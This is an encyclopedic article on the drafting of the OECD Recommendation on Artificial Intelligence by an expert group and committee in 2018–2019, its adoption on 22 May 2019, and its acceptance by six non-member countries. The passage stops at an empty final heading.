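# The adoption of the OECD AI Principles in May 2019 and their uptake by the G20 in June 2019

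## How an OECD committee prepared the draft, May 2018 to March 2019

The OECD AI Principles are a short set of standards for the development and use of artificial intelligence. They were adopted on 22 May 2019 by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental organisation based in Paris. The OECD describes them as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Their formal title is the Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence, and they are number OECD/LEGAL/0449 in the organisation's register of legal instruments.

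A committee of national officials agreed the wording of the text in March 2019. The OECD Council, the organisation's governing body, adopted it in May at a meeting of ministers. In June the G20, a forum of large economies, attached the two main sections to a ministerial statement. People have since used "signed", "adopted", "endorsed" and "welcomed" loosely for these three acts, which differ a good deal in weight. The committee stage is the least known of the three.

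### What the OECD and the G20 can ask of governments

In 2019 the OECD had 36 member countries, mostly wealthy democracies but also including Mexico, Chile and Turkey. It collects statistics, compares national policies and draws up common standards. Its permanent staff, the secretariat, works under a Secretary-General, who was then Angel Gurría. Every member is represented on the Council, normally by an ambassador and once a year by a minister. Specialised committees of national delegates sit below the Council and prepare most of what it adopts.

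The AI text is a Recommendation, which the OECD Council can make under Article 5(b) of the organisation's founding Convention of 1960. Under Article 5(a), the Council can also take Decisions, which bind every member that does not abstain. According to the notes printed with the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Recommendations are not legally binding, but "practice accords them great moral force", and the other members expect a government that accepts one to do its utmost to carry it out. A member that does not intend to do so usually abstains, though no rule obliges it to. A government accepts a Recommendation by letting it pass, with no signature or parliamentary ratification required.

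Unlike the OECD, the G20 has no founding treaty, permanent secretariat or legal instruments of its own. In 2019 its members were the European Union and nineteen countries, including China, India and Russia, which do not belong to the OECD. Its ministers and leaders meet and issue statements under a presidency that changes every year and that Japan held in 2019.

### What the text contains

The Recommendation opens with five definitions. An "AI system" is a machine-based system that can, "for a given set ...", make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. The "AI system lifecycle" runs from design and data through testing and deployment to operation and monitoring. "AI knowledge" covers the skills and resources, from code to governance, needed to take part in that lifecycle. "AI actors" are the organisations and individuals with an active role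 in the lifecycle, and "stakeholders" are everyone involved in AI systems or affected by them.

Section 1 contains the five principles. The Council recommends that governments promote and implement them. It also calls on AI actors, in practice the companies and public bodies that build or run AI systems, to do the same.

| Principle | Main duty | Limiting words |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Stakeholders should pursue good outcomes for people and the planet, such as less inequality | None, but the outcomes are only examples |
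| 1.2 Human-centred values and fairness | AI actors should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, and put safeguards in place | The safeguards should be "appropriate to the context" |
| 1.3 Transparency and explainability | AI actors should give people enough information to know they are dealing with AI, understand an outcome and challenge it | "consistent with the state of art" |
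| 1.4 Robustness, security and safety | Systems should function properly throughout their life; AI actors should keep them traceable and manage risk | No "unreasonable safety risk"; "their ability to act" |
| 1.5 Accountability | AI actors should answer for the proper functioning of systems and for respect of the other principles | "based on their roles" |

The phrase about the state of the art qualifies duties in four of the five principles, so a company could cite it under principle 1.3 if nobody yet knows how to explain its model. Principle 1.2, however, states the duty to respect human rights without a limiting phrase and qualifies only the safeguards meant to secure it, such as a "capacity for human determination".

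Section 2 makes five recommendations to governments only: invest in AI research and development, foster a digital ecosystem for AI, shape an enabling policy environment, build human capacity and prepare for changes in the labour market, and co-operate internationally. The wording is softest on spending and new measures, where governments "should consider" long-term public investment, open datasets, data trusts and controlled environments for testing new systems. It is slightly firmer on workers, where governments "should take steps", including through social dialogue, to ensure a fair transition as AI spreads.

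The Recommendation's closing paragraphs invite governments that have not accepted it to do so. They also instruct the committee that drafted it to continue its work on AI and develop better measurements; write practical guidance and report on progress by the end of December 2019; provide a forum for exchanging experience; and monitor implementation, reporting to the Council within five years.

The OECD has since changed the text, replacing the definition of an AI system in November 2023 and revising other passages in May 2024. It replaced "human-defined objectives" with "explicit or implicit objectives", and "human determination" with "human agency and oversight". It also moved the provisions on traceability and risk management from the safety principle to the accountability principle.

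### The decision of May 2018 and the expert group

In a speech in Barcelona on 25 February 2019, Gurría traced the start of the work to Japan's 2016 presidency of the G7, which he said had "ignited a debate" about the economic and social effects of technologies such as AI (Gurría, 2019, *Remarks by Angel Gurría*). The OECD held a Technology Foresight Forum on AI in November 2016 and a conference, "AI: Intelligent Machines, Smart Policies", in October 2017. Its staff meanwhile gathered material for an analytical report on AI in society.

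In May 2018, the Committee on Digital Economy Policy (CDEP), where national delegates deal with digital policy, formally decided to set up a group of experts to "scope principles" that would encourage people to trust and adopt AI. The committee planned to have a draft Council Recommendation ready during 2019. The group was called AIGO, an abbreviation the OECD has also used since 2022 for a permanent working party on AI governance. The 2018 group had no power to commit governments to anything, and the OECD describes it as informal and its product as a "scoping proposal".

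Wonki Min, a vice-minister at South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT, chaired both the expert group and the CDEP, which received the group's proposal. Andrew Wyckoff, the director for science, technology and innovation, and Anne Carblanc, who headed the staff work on digital policy, led the secretariat's efforts.

The group had 55 members, according to the OECD's published list. Thirty-one are listed under the delegations of 23 countries and two under the European Commission. Nine more came from the OECD's recognised advisory bodies, of whom four represented business, two trade unions, two civil society and one the internet's technical community. The other thirteen came by invitation, among them Jack Clark of OpenAI, Verity Harding of DeepMind and Pam Dixon of the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit that studies privacy.

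The United States had three people in the group: Fiona Alexander of the Department of Commerce, Adam Murray of the State Department, and Jim Kurose, who held posts at the National Science Foundation and the White House science office. Two professors, Osamu Sudoh and Susumu Hirano, represented Japan. Three countries outside the OECD also took part, Russia with two experts and Singapore and the United Arab Emirates with one each. The membership list includes nobody from China or India, which would consider the same principles at the G20 a few months later.

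The list also has no delegation from 16 of the 36 OECD members, including Italy and Spain. Those governments had to seek what they wanted from the text mainly through the committee.

### Four meetings, September 2018 to February 2019

The group first met in Paris on 24 and 25 September 2018. The Trade Union Advisory Committee to the OECD (TUAC), which sent two people, reported in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that the principles might range from safeguards for democratic values to "operational parameters for AI systems" and guidelines for policy. Two members of the secretariat presented much the same plan to a network of parliamentarians on 10 October. Their slides, *OECD Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Perset and Nishigata, 2018), divide the future text into general principles, operational principles on design, development and operation, and principles for policy frameworks. The slides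 also have a question mark after "OECD Council Recommendation on AI", although the committee had named that goal in May.

The October plan had three parts, including a separate set of operational principles. The final text has two sections and covers operational matters mostly in the lifecycle definition and in principle 1.4, on traceability and risk management. This matters to companies because a section on how to design and operate a system would probably have been more specific than a clause in a principle on safety.

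The definition of AI changed too. In October Perset and Nishigata described AI as equipping systems with "cognitive functions" that let them act appropriately and with foresight in their environment. By March the definition no longer mentioned cognition and described a system by its outputs and the human-defined objectives it serves. The experts probably had a large part in this change. One of their subgroups, led by Javier Juárez Mojica of Mexico's telecommunications regulator and the Slovenian researcher Marko Grobelnik, worked on the question "What is AI". Another, led by Kurose and the French researcher Nozha Boujemaa, worked on the lifecycle. The abstract of *Scoping the OECD AI principles*, the OECD's later account of the group's deliberations, focuses mainly on these two subjects.

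Members already had draft principles at the second meeting, held in Paris on 12 November. Hirano and Sudoh presented two drafts from Japan's communications ministry, its 2017 guidelines for AI developers and its 2018 principles for AI users. They pressed for the OECD text to reflect both documents, according to Chuo University's *Prof. Hirano and Prof. Sudoh attend the meeting of the AI expert* (2019).

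The third meeting took place at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 16 and 17 January 2019, the day after a policy congress there. Chuo University reported that the two professors this time argued for a newer Japanese document, the draft principles of a "human-centric AI society", which a Cabinet Office study group under Sudoh had prepared. The preamble of the Recommendation refers to a "human-centric approach to trustworthy AI", and principle 1.2 to "human-centred values". This wording fits the university's account of Japanese influence, but the university employed Hirano and was about to employ Sudoh, and TUAC had also been calling for a human-centred approach to digital change.

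The last meeting was in Dubai in February, in connection with the World Government Summit, which the Emirati government hosts annually. World Privacy Forum's *OECD AI Expert Group Meeting* dated it 7 to 9 February and gave its purpose as completing discussion of "a principles framework". Gurría told the Barcelona audience later that month that the experts had "reached agreement on a set of proposed values and policies". They had agreed as individuals, so he could only hope that governments would adopt guidelines by the middle of the year.

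### The committee agrees the wording

According to the OECD's summary, the experts delivered a final output document, from which the CDEP developed a draft Recommendation in consultation with other OECD bodies, which the summary does not name. The CDEP then approved the draft.

Japanese records suggest more overlap between the experts' work and the governments' negotiation. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *報告書２０１９（案）概要* (2019), an April 2019 summary of a forthcoming report, records that the CDEP discussed the draft Recommendation at two sessions, in November 2018 and March 2019, on the basis of the experts' work. Government delegates were therefore probably discussing the text while the experts still had two meetings left. The schedule also suggests this, because barely five weeks separated the Dubai meeting from the committee's final session, which is little time for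 36 governments to begin and finish a negotiation.

That session was a special meeting at OECD headquarters on 14 and 15 March. Pam Dixon, who had been one of the invited experts, attended as a civil society delegate. Just before the decision, the World Privacy Forum's *OECD Committee on Digital Economic Policy meeting, WPF delegate* (2019) reported that the experts had finished their task of preparing "an initial draft" and that the committee was now reviewing their proposal.

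The committee approved the final draft on Friday 15 March, at about four in the afternoon according to Dixon (2019) in *OECD draft Council Recommendation of AI is now final*, and agreed to send it to the Council. Dixon wrote that the CDEP had "adopted the Guidelines" and that the Council would formally adopt the Recommendation in May. Only the second statement is correct under OECD law, because the OECD had no Recommendation on AI until the Council acted.

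The delegates may have finished so quickly partly because they postponed much of the work. The Japanese ministry noted that the draft contained only principles and brief explanations, and that the CDEP would take up concrete measures separately, from July. The committee discussed practical guidance on 1 and 2 July but produced no "concrete outputs", according to an official of the United States Council for International Business (USCIB). The secretariat was to revise the guidance for another round of meetings in November.

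### What participants said about the drafting

The negotiation is hard to reconstruct. No minutes of the expert group's four meetings appear to be public, nor do the CDEP's records of its November and March sessions, the successive drafts, or delegations' comments on them. *Scoping the OECD AI principles*, published on 15 November 2019, nearly six months after the Council acted, covers the experts' deliberations but not the bargaining among governments. In at least one national report, Juárez Mojica (2018) described the first expert meeting to the board of the Mexican regulator, as Mexican law required. The other available accounts come from organisations that took part and had reason to view their own role favourably.

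The business group USCIB wrote in July 2019 that experts from Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft had "actively shaped" the Recommendation. The membership list partly confirms that they took part. It names IBM and Microsoft as the employers of two of the four business representatives but gives no employer for the other two. DeepMind, which belongs to Google's parent company, had an invited expert. The list does not show how much influence these experts had, and USCIB did not point to any sentence that its members had changed.

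Civil society groups made a similar claim. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group whose head, Marc Rotenberg, sat in the expert group, wrote in *OECD Announces AI Principles, 42 Nations Endorse* that civil society had "played a key role". EPIC (2019) reported that Rotenberg urged the OECD to adopt a "bold" framework that would protect fundamental rights at an OECD summit in Paris on 11 March, four days before the committee's approval. Dixon, writing on the day of the approval, called the final version strong and praised its protections for human rights and privacy, but said that only time would reveal whether its effect could match that of the OECD's privacy guidelines, an earlier Recommendation.

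The trade unions' account is the most useful because TUAC published its demands in the autumn of 2018, so readers can compare them with the result. TUAC wanted help for workers whose jobs AI would change, human control over AI systems, a right to an explanation, and audits against bias. The Recommendation addresses each of these in weaker form: a fair transition "through social dialogue", a capacity for human determination, information that lets people challenge an outcome, and risk management that covers bias. It also mentions internationally recognised labour rights. It does not include collective bargaining, rules on liability or the compulsory testing that TUAC had asked for.

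TUAC's public complaints that March concerned the OECD's wider project on digitalisation, not the AI draft. TUAC's *Outcomes of the OECD's Going Digital first phase* objected that the project's policy report leaned towards adapting existing regulation and encouraging "regulatory sandboxes", in which firms try out new products under relaxed or supervised conditions. Recommendation 2.3 of the AI text, which the CDEP approved in the same week, contains a closely related idea. It encourages governments to consider "a controlled environment in which AI systems can be tested".

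## The adoption by OECD ministers on 22 May 2019

The draft that the CDEP approved in March became an OECD Recommendation on 22 May 2019, the first day of that year's Ministerial Council Meeting in Paris. Slovakia chaired the meeting, with Canada and South Korea as vice-chairs, and the Slovak prime minister, Peter Pellegrini, presented the AI principles with Gurría. The meeting's theme, "Harnessing Digital Transition for Sustainable Development", also covered digital taxation, competition, data, jobs and trade.

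AI was not every government's priority. Canada's minister, Jim Carr, led discussions on trade and competition. Neither Global Affairs Canada's *Minister Carr to attend 2019 OECD Ministerial Council Meeting* (2019) nor its follow-up release, *Canada vice-chairs 2019 OECD Ministerial Council Meeting and hosts WTO reform meeting* (2019), mentions AI. Brazil, China, India, Indonesia and South Africa also took part as "key partners" of the OECD, according to *OECD:n ministerikokous (MCM) 22.-23.5.2019* (2019), from Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs. China and India, which had nobody in the expert group, were therefore represented at the meeting that adopted the text, but they had no vote in the Council.

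### How the Council adopted the text

Article 6 of the OECD's founding treaty, the *Text of the Convention on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development* (1960), requires "mutual agreement of all the Members" for a recommendation. Each member has one vote and can block a recommendation by objecting. If a member abstains, the recommendation applies only to the other members. None of the 36 member governments blocked the AI Recommendation, and all 36 are on the list of adherents that the OECD printed with it, so it appears that none abstained either.

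Under the OECD Convention, a text the Council adopts has the same legal effect whether ministers or ambassadors attend. The ministers' presence gave the AI Principles publicity and some political weight.

Many reports said that the countries had signed the principles. National Observer's *Forty-two countries adopt principles for artificial intelligence* (2019) says their representatives "put their signatures to" a four-page document, and Agence Europe's *OECD adopts recommendation on ethical dimension of artificial intelligence* says they "signed a joint text". The OECD's press office may have encouraged this. Its release of 22 May said the countries "signed up to" the principles (OECD, 2019). The idiom means that they agreed to the principles, but a hurried reader could easily take it literally.

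There may also have been a real signing of some kind. *OECD recommendation on Artificial Intelligence adopted (22 May 2019)* (2019), by the Permanent Delegation of Japan to the OECD, describes a "signing ceremony" at which a Japanese vice-minister spoke. Regardless of any signing, the Recommendation applies to OECD members because the Council adopted it. The published text carries a date of adoption but no signatures.

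*U.S. Joins with OECD in Adopting Global AI Principles* (Alexander, 2019), on a US Commerce Department website, used a more misleading term, "international agreement". In the OECD's classification, international agreements are a separate kind of instrument and legally bind the parties. Fiona Alexander had sat in the expert group and presumably knew this, so she probably used the words in their everyday sense.

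### The chair's statement and the limits of the agreement

The ministers failed to agree on a comprehensive statement at the end of the meeting, for the third year in a row, according to TUAC (2019). Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs attributed the failure to disputes over the statement's passages on international trade and the environment. Two lesser documents took the statement's place.

The Council formally adopted the OECD's *2019 Ministerial Council Statement* (2019) on 23 May. It is barely a page long and mostly lists approved texts, starting with the AI Recommendation, followed by the revised Codes of Liberalisation, guidelines against corruption in state-owned enterprises and a declaration on public sector innovation. The substance of the discussions is in the OECD's *Statement of the MCM 2019 Chair* (2019), which was not adopted and records "the understanding of the Chair" about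 who agreed to what.

The chair reported that "All Members" agreed on AI, taxation, competition, privacy and data, among other things, but only "a prevailing number of Members" agreed on trade, climate and the environment, the future of work, and digital technology for development. The chair's statement does not name the dissenters, but on climate it refers to "Members that are committed to the implementation of the Paris Agreement". The Trump administration had announced in 2017 that the United States would leave that agreement.

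The Trump administration agreed with 35 other governments on AI during the same two days that the group split over trade and climate. This was probably partly because officials had prepared the new instruments before the meeting, as TUAC noted, so ministers only had to let the AI text pass.

The chair's paragraph on the future of work, which mentions social protection and "decent work", supports this explanation. Only a prevailing number of members backed that paragraph, yet all 36 had accepted an AI Recommendation under which governments should ensure "a fair transition for workers" and AI actors should respect labour rights. It seems that at least one government accepted labour language in a text its officials had already negotiated, but not in the chair's new paragraph.

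The United States also had its own reasons to take part. An OECD official told National Observer that Washington wanted to keep some control over international technology agreements and worried that the Europeans had become the global rule-setters since the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. Anne Carblanc of the OECD secretariat told the same outlet that the Americans had been "making compromises" throughout the negotiation, but she did not specify them.

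None of this amounts to agreement on regulation. According to the chair's paragraph on AI, the Recommendation supports a "predictable, stable, yet adaptive policy environment", which a government could accept whether it planned a strict AI law or none. Broad wording also helped elsewhere in the statement. "All Members" pledged to counter terrorist use of the internet, although the White House had recently declined to support the Christchurch Call, an appeal against online extremism backed by New Zealand and France (Pressman and Lashinsky, 2019, *Data Sheet—Trump's Smart Move on Artificial Intelligence*).

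The differences over regulation became public within nine months. On 19 February 2020 the EU published plans to classify some AI technologies as "high risk" and potentially regulate them strictly. The next day Michael Kratsios, who had presented the American position in Paris, discussed the EU's policy at a think tank in Washington. Rademacher's *Kratsios Highlights Differences Between U.S. and E.U. Approaches to A.I* reported the event as a contrast between the two approaches.

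The chair's statement is also imprecise about the European Union, which takes part in the OECD's work without being a member. A footnote counts the EU among the "All Members" who "have adopted" the Recommendation, but the EU is not on the list of adherents that the OECD printed in 2020. The shorter statement that the Council adopted is more precise, with one footnote for everyone who attended, including the EU, and another for those who adopted the AI text, "OECD Members together with relevant adhering Partners".

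### How officials presented the text

Gurría said in an OECD press release that the principles would be "a global reference point for trustworthy AI". In the same release, the OECD compared them with two of its earlier non-binding texts, the privacy guidelines of 1980 and the principles of corporate governance. In an opening address quoted by National Observer, Gurría also spoke of public worries about AI systems "codifying or reinforcing existing biases" and infringing on privacy.

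Kratsios, then deputy assistant to the president for technology policy, gave a more combative speech. The White House's *Speeches, Testimony, and Interviews* page dates it to 22 May, but Kratsios told the audience that "tomorrow, we will unveil" the text, so he almost certainly spoke on the 21st. In the version reposted by LittleSis, an online database of powerful people and organisations, he presented the Recommendation as a commitment by America and "like-minded democracies". He said it called for "flexible, light touch policy environments", and warned that "onerous and duplicative regulations" would give authoritarian governments an advantage.

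Both American officials linked the text to the executive order on AI that President Trump had signed in February 2019. Kratsios said the Recommendation addressed many of the same issues as the order. Alexander wrote that it "aligns with" the order, which sets goals for keeping American leadership in AI and calls for officials to work with international partners. She also described the OECD as a place where the United States could "continue to promote a pro-innovation agenda".

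Japan was chairing the G20 that year. Its representative, Vice-Minister Watanabe of the communications ministry, said Japan wanted to deepen the G20's discussion of AI "based on the recommendation", according to the Permanent Delegation of Japan to the OECD. The OECD had already announced in its press release that G20 leaders would discuss the principles.

Canada made its main statement on AI after a G7 meeting of digital ministers that month, when it and France announced a declaration for the international panel on AI that they were planning. *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (Government of Canada, 2019) lists values that overlap heavily with the OECD's, including a "human-centric and ethical approach", transparency, trust and accountability. The OECD's press release reported that the European Commission backed the principles, and mentioned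 the ethics guidelines that the Commission's expert group had produced in April.

Smaller members also emphasised different aims. Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs told parliament that the aim was to have AI systems developed responsibly, safely and transparently. Chronicle.lu (2019), reporting on the Luxembourg finance minister's visit, described the Recommendation as ten recommendations "to encourage the industrial spread" of AI. Both descriptions have some basis, because the Recommendation is meant to promote both trust in AI and its adoption.

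### "Light touch" policy and the wording of the text

Kratsios made the most specific claims about the content, and readers can check them against the 2019 wording.

| Kratsios's description | Wording of the Recommendation |
|---|---|
| "flexible, light touch policy environments" | Neither "flexible" nor "light touch" appears; 2.3 has "an agile transition" from research to deployment |
| "encourage innovation and competition" | The same words in 2.3, followed by "for trustworthy AI" |
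| "open data sets" | 2.1 asks governments to consider investing in open datasets that "are representative and respect privacy" |
| "respect for intellectual property" | Only in the preamble, among areas where existing law may already apply to AI |
| "free, fair, and reciprocal markets" | Absent |

Recommendation 2.3 partly supports Kratsios, since its heading refers to an "enabling policy environment" and it favours controlled testing. But it also recommends that governments "review and adapt, as appropriate" their regulatory frameworks, which could mean repealing rules, amending them or writing new ones. The preamble notes that governments may need to develop "new approaches" where existing frameworks do not fit. The text therefore permits light-touch regulation, among other policies. The word "flexibility" entered recommendation 2.3 only in the May 2024 revision, when the OECD added a sentence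 on "outcome-based approaches".

Principle 1.2 fits his account less well. Of the values the principle lists, Kratsios named freedom, the rule of law, privacy and the dignity of the individual, but left out equality, diversity, fairness, social justice and "internationally recognised labour rights". EPIC's *OECD to Announce International Standard for AI*, published shortly before the adoption, quoted those words. The principle asks AI actors to respect these values throughout a system's life, and a government that took it seriously might well conclude that it needed more rules against discrimination.

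The phrase "like-minded democracies" describes the OECD's membership in 2019 reasonably well, but a country does not have to be a democracy to join the Recommendation. The Recommendation invites all "non-Adherents" to accept it, although they would be accepting a text that refers to democratic values.

### The claim to be the first intergovernmental standard

The OECD's press release called the Recommendation "the first set of intergovernmental policy guidelines" on AI, while the notes printed with the text call it "the first intergovernmental standard on AI". The OECD still used the stronger wording in 2026.

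Governments had made joint statements on AI before. In April 2018, all EU member states and Norway signed a ministerial declaration on AI, but it dealt with co-operation between them rather than principles for AI systems.

The EU's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published on 8 April 2019, six weeks before the ministers met, are closer in content. *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Ó Fathaigh, 2019) explains that they came from an independent expert group set up by the European Commission, so National Observer was wrong to report that they established consensus among EU members. The foreign ministers of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, agreed on 17 May to examine whether a legal framework for AI was feasible.

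Even with these rivals, the claim is correct if it means a general set of AI principles that governments themselves adopted. However, "standard" is a stronger word than "guidelines". To an engineer, a standard is something a product can pass or fail, and nobody could test a system against the phrase "appropriate to the context". Under Recommendation 2.5, governments should promote "global technical standards" for AI, so the drafters evidently thought those still had to be developed.

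In May 2019, China had not accepted the Principles, and Agence Europe noted that several EU countries, including Bulgaria, Croatia and Cyprus, had not either.

### Reactions in May 2019

Much of the press coverage focused on the Trump administration's decision to join. MIT Technology Review wrote that the administration "might be building walls" but was eager for alliances on AI, and contrasted the principles with China's use of face recognition and surveillance against ethnic groups. In *Fortune*'s technology newsletter, Pressman and Lashinsky called the principles "mostly fluffy stuff" and compared them to "motherhood and apple pie", an American expression for things nobody could oppose. They still thought it "undeniably better" for the United States to join such a framework than to stay out.

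The business group USCIB (2019) wrote approvingly that the principles "are not prescriptive", the quality that *Fortune* mocked. BSA (2019), which represents software companies, welcomed a "positive international step". EPIC also welcomed the text but wanted firmer rules to follow it, and repeated Rotenberg's call from earlier in the year for democratic countries to establish "red lines for certain AI applications". The Recommendation does not identify any use of AI that governments should forbid.

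A week after the adoption, Jessica Cussins Newman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, answered sceptics in The Hill's *3 reasons you should pay attention to the OECD AI principles*. She conceded that people were tired of lists of AI principles, but argued that this one had united countries from several regions, including the United States, and covered more ground than most national strategies, which tended to concentrate on research. She also expected early practical use, because the American standards institute NIST was then preparing a plan for technical standards on AI. She argued that if even a few powerful OECD countries turned the principles into national policy, that might be enough to influence the multinational companies leading AI development.

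In reply to the charge of vagueness, the OECD conceded in its press release that the principles were not legally binding, but pointed out that its 1980 privacy guidelines were not either and now "underlie many privacy laws" in the United States, Europe and Asia. This precedent shows that a non-binding text can matter, but it is a weaker answer to *Fortune*, which had complained about the content. The privacy guidelines set limits on collecting and using personal data, so legislators had something definite to copy. The AI principles contain less definite material, although the definitions and the duty to let people challenge an outcome are concrete enough to borrow.

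The older guidelines also took longer to prepare. According to the OECD, it first took an interest in privacy and cross-border data flows in 1969. It held a seminar in 1974 and a symposium in 1977 before convening an expert group under the Australian Michael Kirby. The text was finished eleven years after the OECD first took an interest. For AI, two and a half years passed between the foresight forum of November 2016 and adoption, and the experts had about five months.

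In 2024 the committee that had drafted the Recommendation reported to the Council on the OECD's first formal review of it. The committee, which had an interest in a favourable verdict, called the Recommendation a "significant and useful international reference" for national policymaking. According to the OECD's summary of the report, the committee also found that some provisions needed updating "to clarify the substance".

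## The countries outside the OECD that joined

When the OECD announced on 22 May 2019 that 42 countries had agreed to the AI Principles, it had 36 members. The other six countries were Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. They had no vote in the Council and its decision did not cover them, so each had to accept the Recommendation separately, which the OECD calls adherence.

### How a non-member joins

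A non-member country normally starts the process by asking to join. In a report to ministers dated 7 May 2019, the OECD (2019) counted 755 cases in which a non-member had joined one of its legal instruments, and listed pending requests separately. Brazil had 64 pending. The committee responsible for the subject considers each request, and for the AI Principles that would be the CDEP. In an earlier report to ministers, the OECD (2017) made planned adherences conditional on the country confirming that it wanted to join and meeting the legal requirements for non-members.

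Those requirements vary a good deal. The OECD examines a non-member country's policies before that country can join the Codes of Liberalisation, binding rules on opening up capital movements and cross-border services. Peru had been under examination since 2017. The OECD's AI Recommendation requires no such examination.

Other governments still have some say. The Council's rules on partnerships do not set out the steps of adherence, but the version the OECD (2022) adopted bars non-members from discussions of another country's adherence to an instrument they have not joined, which implies that such discussions take place.

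A non-member that joins takes on the same non-binding commitments as a member, and the Recommendation uses the term "Adherents" for both. Members are covered unless they abstain, whereas a non-member must agree to be covered. Any member could also have blocked the 2023 and 2024 revisions, but Argentina and Brazil, as non-members, could not.

The OECD follows up mainly through a survey of national AI policies, which it sends out twice a year. By January 2024, 70 jurisdictions were reporting to it, according to the OECD (2024), although only 46 governments had joined the Recommendation. A country can therefore take part in the monitoring without joining.

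### The six that joined in May 2019

All six wanted to join the OECD, and Colombia had almost done so. The OECD's report of 7 May describes their position two weeks before the ministers met.

| Country | Standing with the OECD | Instruments joined | Further requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | Applied for membership in 2016–17 | 45 | 10 |
| Brazil | Applied in May 2017 | 74 | 64 |
| Colombia | Had only to deposit its instrument of accession | Not listed | Not listed |
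| Costa Rica | In the accession process | 36 | Under discussion as part of accession |
| Peru | Applied in November 2016 | 41 | 4 |
| Romania | Applied in 2016–17 | 42 | 15 |

Bulgaria and Croatia, the only other countries with pending membership applications, did not join the AI Principles. They had joined 18 and 9 OECD instruments respectively, far fewer than the six countries that did.

This pattern suggests that the six joined at least partly to strengthen their case for membership. According to TUAC's *OECD Membership and the Values of the Organisation* (2018), a framework that the OECD adopted in 2017 expected applicants to have joined about a dozen of its instruments and bodies, or to be making progress towards them. The AI Recommendation did not exist yet, so it cannot have been on that list. But according to the OECD's *Standard-Setting Review* (2021), OECD committees assess every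 country in the accession process against all the legal instruments in force. An applicant that joined the AI Recommendation early would therefore have one less item to settle later.

The six had also joined such texts together before. Agence Europe's *OECD countries and 12 emerging countries commit to more responsible conduct* lists all of them among the non-members that accepted guidance for companies in May 2018. They probably accepted the AI Principles more because of a general policy of joining OECD standards than because of a special interest in AI.

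Argentina's explanation fits this reading. The Foreign Ministry's *Argentina consolidates its presence at OECD and WTO* (2019) reports that the head of the delegation, Horacio Reyser, linked the country's presence at that week's meetings to its commitment to "a modern and competitive economy". The ministry added that Argentina had "signed" the first international instrument on AI, with values focused on people and "job preservation". The phrase "job preservation" is inaccurate. Recommendation 2.4 calls for support for workers affected by displacement, so its drafters evidently expected some jobs to disappear.

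Brazil's president, Jair Bolsonaro, spoke at Davos in January 2019 of incorporating "the best international practices", such as those of the OECD. He was describing a general policy and did not refer to AI. Brazil had joined 39 OECD instruments in the two years since it applied for membership. Its application gained momentum in May 2019, the same month the AI Principles were adopted, when the United States formally announced its support, according to LatinNews' *Brazil steps up push for OECD membership* (2019).

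Colombia and Costa Rica, whose accession the chair's statement mentioned, would probably have had to take a position on the text soon anyway. Colombia joined the OECD in 2020. Costa Rica was still undergoing committee reviews and joined in 2021. Its accession roadmap allowed agreed exceptions to the OECD's substantive instruments but not to its internal rules.

Peru had worked through a programme of OECD policy reviews between 2015 and 2017, and its government had issued 29 decrees that put OECD standards into national law. Romania held the presidency of the Council of the EU in the first half of 2019. It was also drafting an action plan with the OECD, and the prime minister's office co-ordinated this work.

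Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania probably all joined at the May 2019 meeting, although an OECD flyer from that month omits Peru and Romania. AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD principles on artificial intelligence* (2019), a repost of the OECD's announcement, lists all six as having signed up at the meeting. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, includes both Peru and Romania in its list for 22 May. On 24 May, Argentina's Foreign Ministry counted 41 other countries, which is correct only if both are included. Most likely the OECD prepared the flyer before their confirmations arrived, or left them out by mistake.

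### Taking part without joining

None of the six non-OECD countries that joined had a delegation in the expert group that scoped the principles. Russia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates had delegations but were not among the 42 countries that adopted the principles.

A country can attend an OECD committee without accepting its texts. A non-member can come to single meetings as an "Invitee", to all non-confidential meetings as a "Participant", or to nearly everything as an "Associate", with much the same rights as a member. Under the OECD's 2022 rules, a committee's conclusions bind a Participant only if it expressly agrees to them, but they bind an Associate unless it objects. Brazil became a Participant in the CDEP in 2018, so it could attend the committee's non-confidential meetings while governments were preparing the AI text. Thailand had also recently become a Participant by May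 2019, but it did not join the Recommendation.

Of the 20 partners in the OECD's table, Russia had the widest gap between its participation in the OECD's work and its acceptance of OECD instruments. In May 2019 it took part in 30 OECD bodies and projects, more than any other partner, but it had joined 26 instruments, compared with Brazil's 74, and had no pending requests to join more. By December 2023 Singapore had accepted the AI Recommendation, but Russia and the United Arab Emirates had not.

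A government that has not joined the AI Principles has not necessarily rejected their content. The OECD reported in 2021 that partner countries had aligned their policies with its standards in several areas, even where they had made no "request for formal adherence". Such alignment is hard to verify for a text as general as the AI Principles, since a government could follow most of them without having read them.

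### The position of the European Union

The EU backed the Recommendation in 2019 but was not one of the 42 countries that adopted it. A protocol to the OECD's founding Convention allows the European Commission to take part in the organisation's work. Its officials sit in the committees, but it has no vote in the OECD Council.

The chair's 2019 statement did not clearly separate the EU from the adherents. The OECD's 2024 report does, referring to policies from "the 46 Adherents to the Recommendation and the European Union".

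The EU's support did not commit its member states. Of the 28 countries that belonged to the EU in May 2019, 24 accepted the Recommendation, 23 of them as OECD members and Romania as a non-member. Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus and Malta did not. Malta had accepted it by December 2023, but the other three had not, although the OECD had decided in January 2022 to open accession talks with Bulgaria and Croatia (OECD, *Active with Brazil 2022*, 2022).

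According to the OECD, the EU's AI Act uses the OECD's updated definition of an AI system. The Act applies in every member state, so the definition became part of binding law in Bulgaria, Croatia and Cyprus, although they had not accepted the non-binding text it came from.

### Later adherents and the current total

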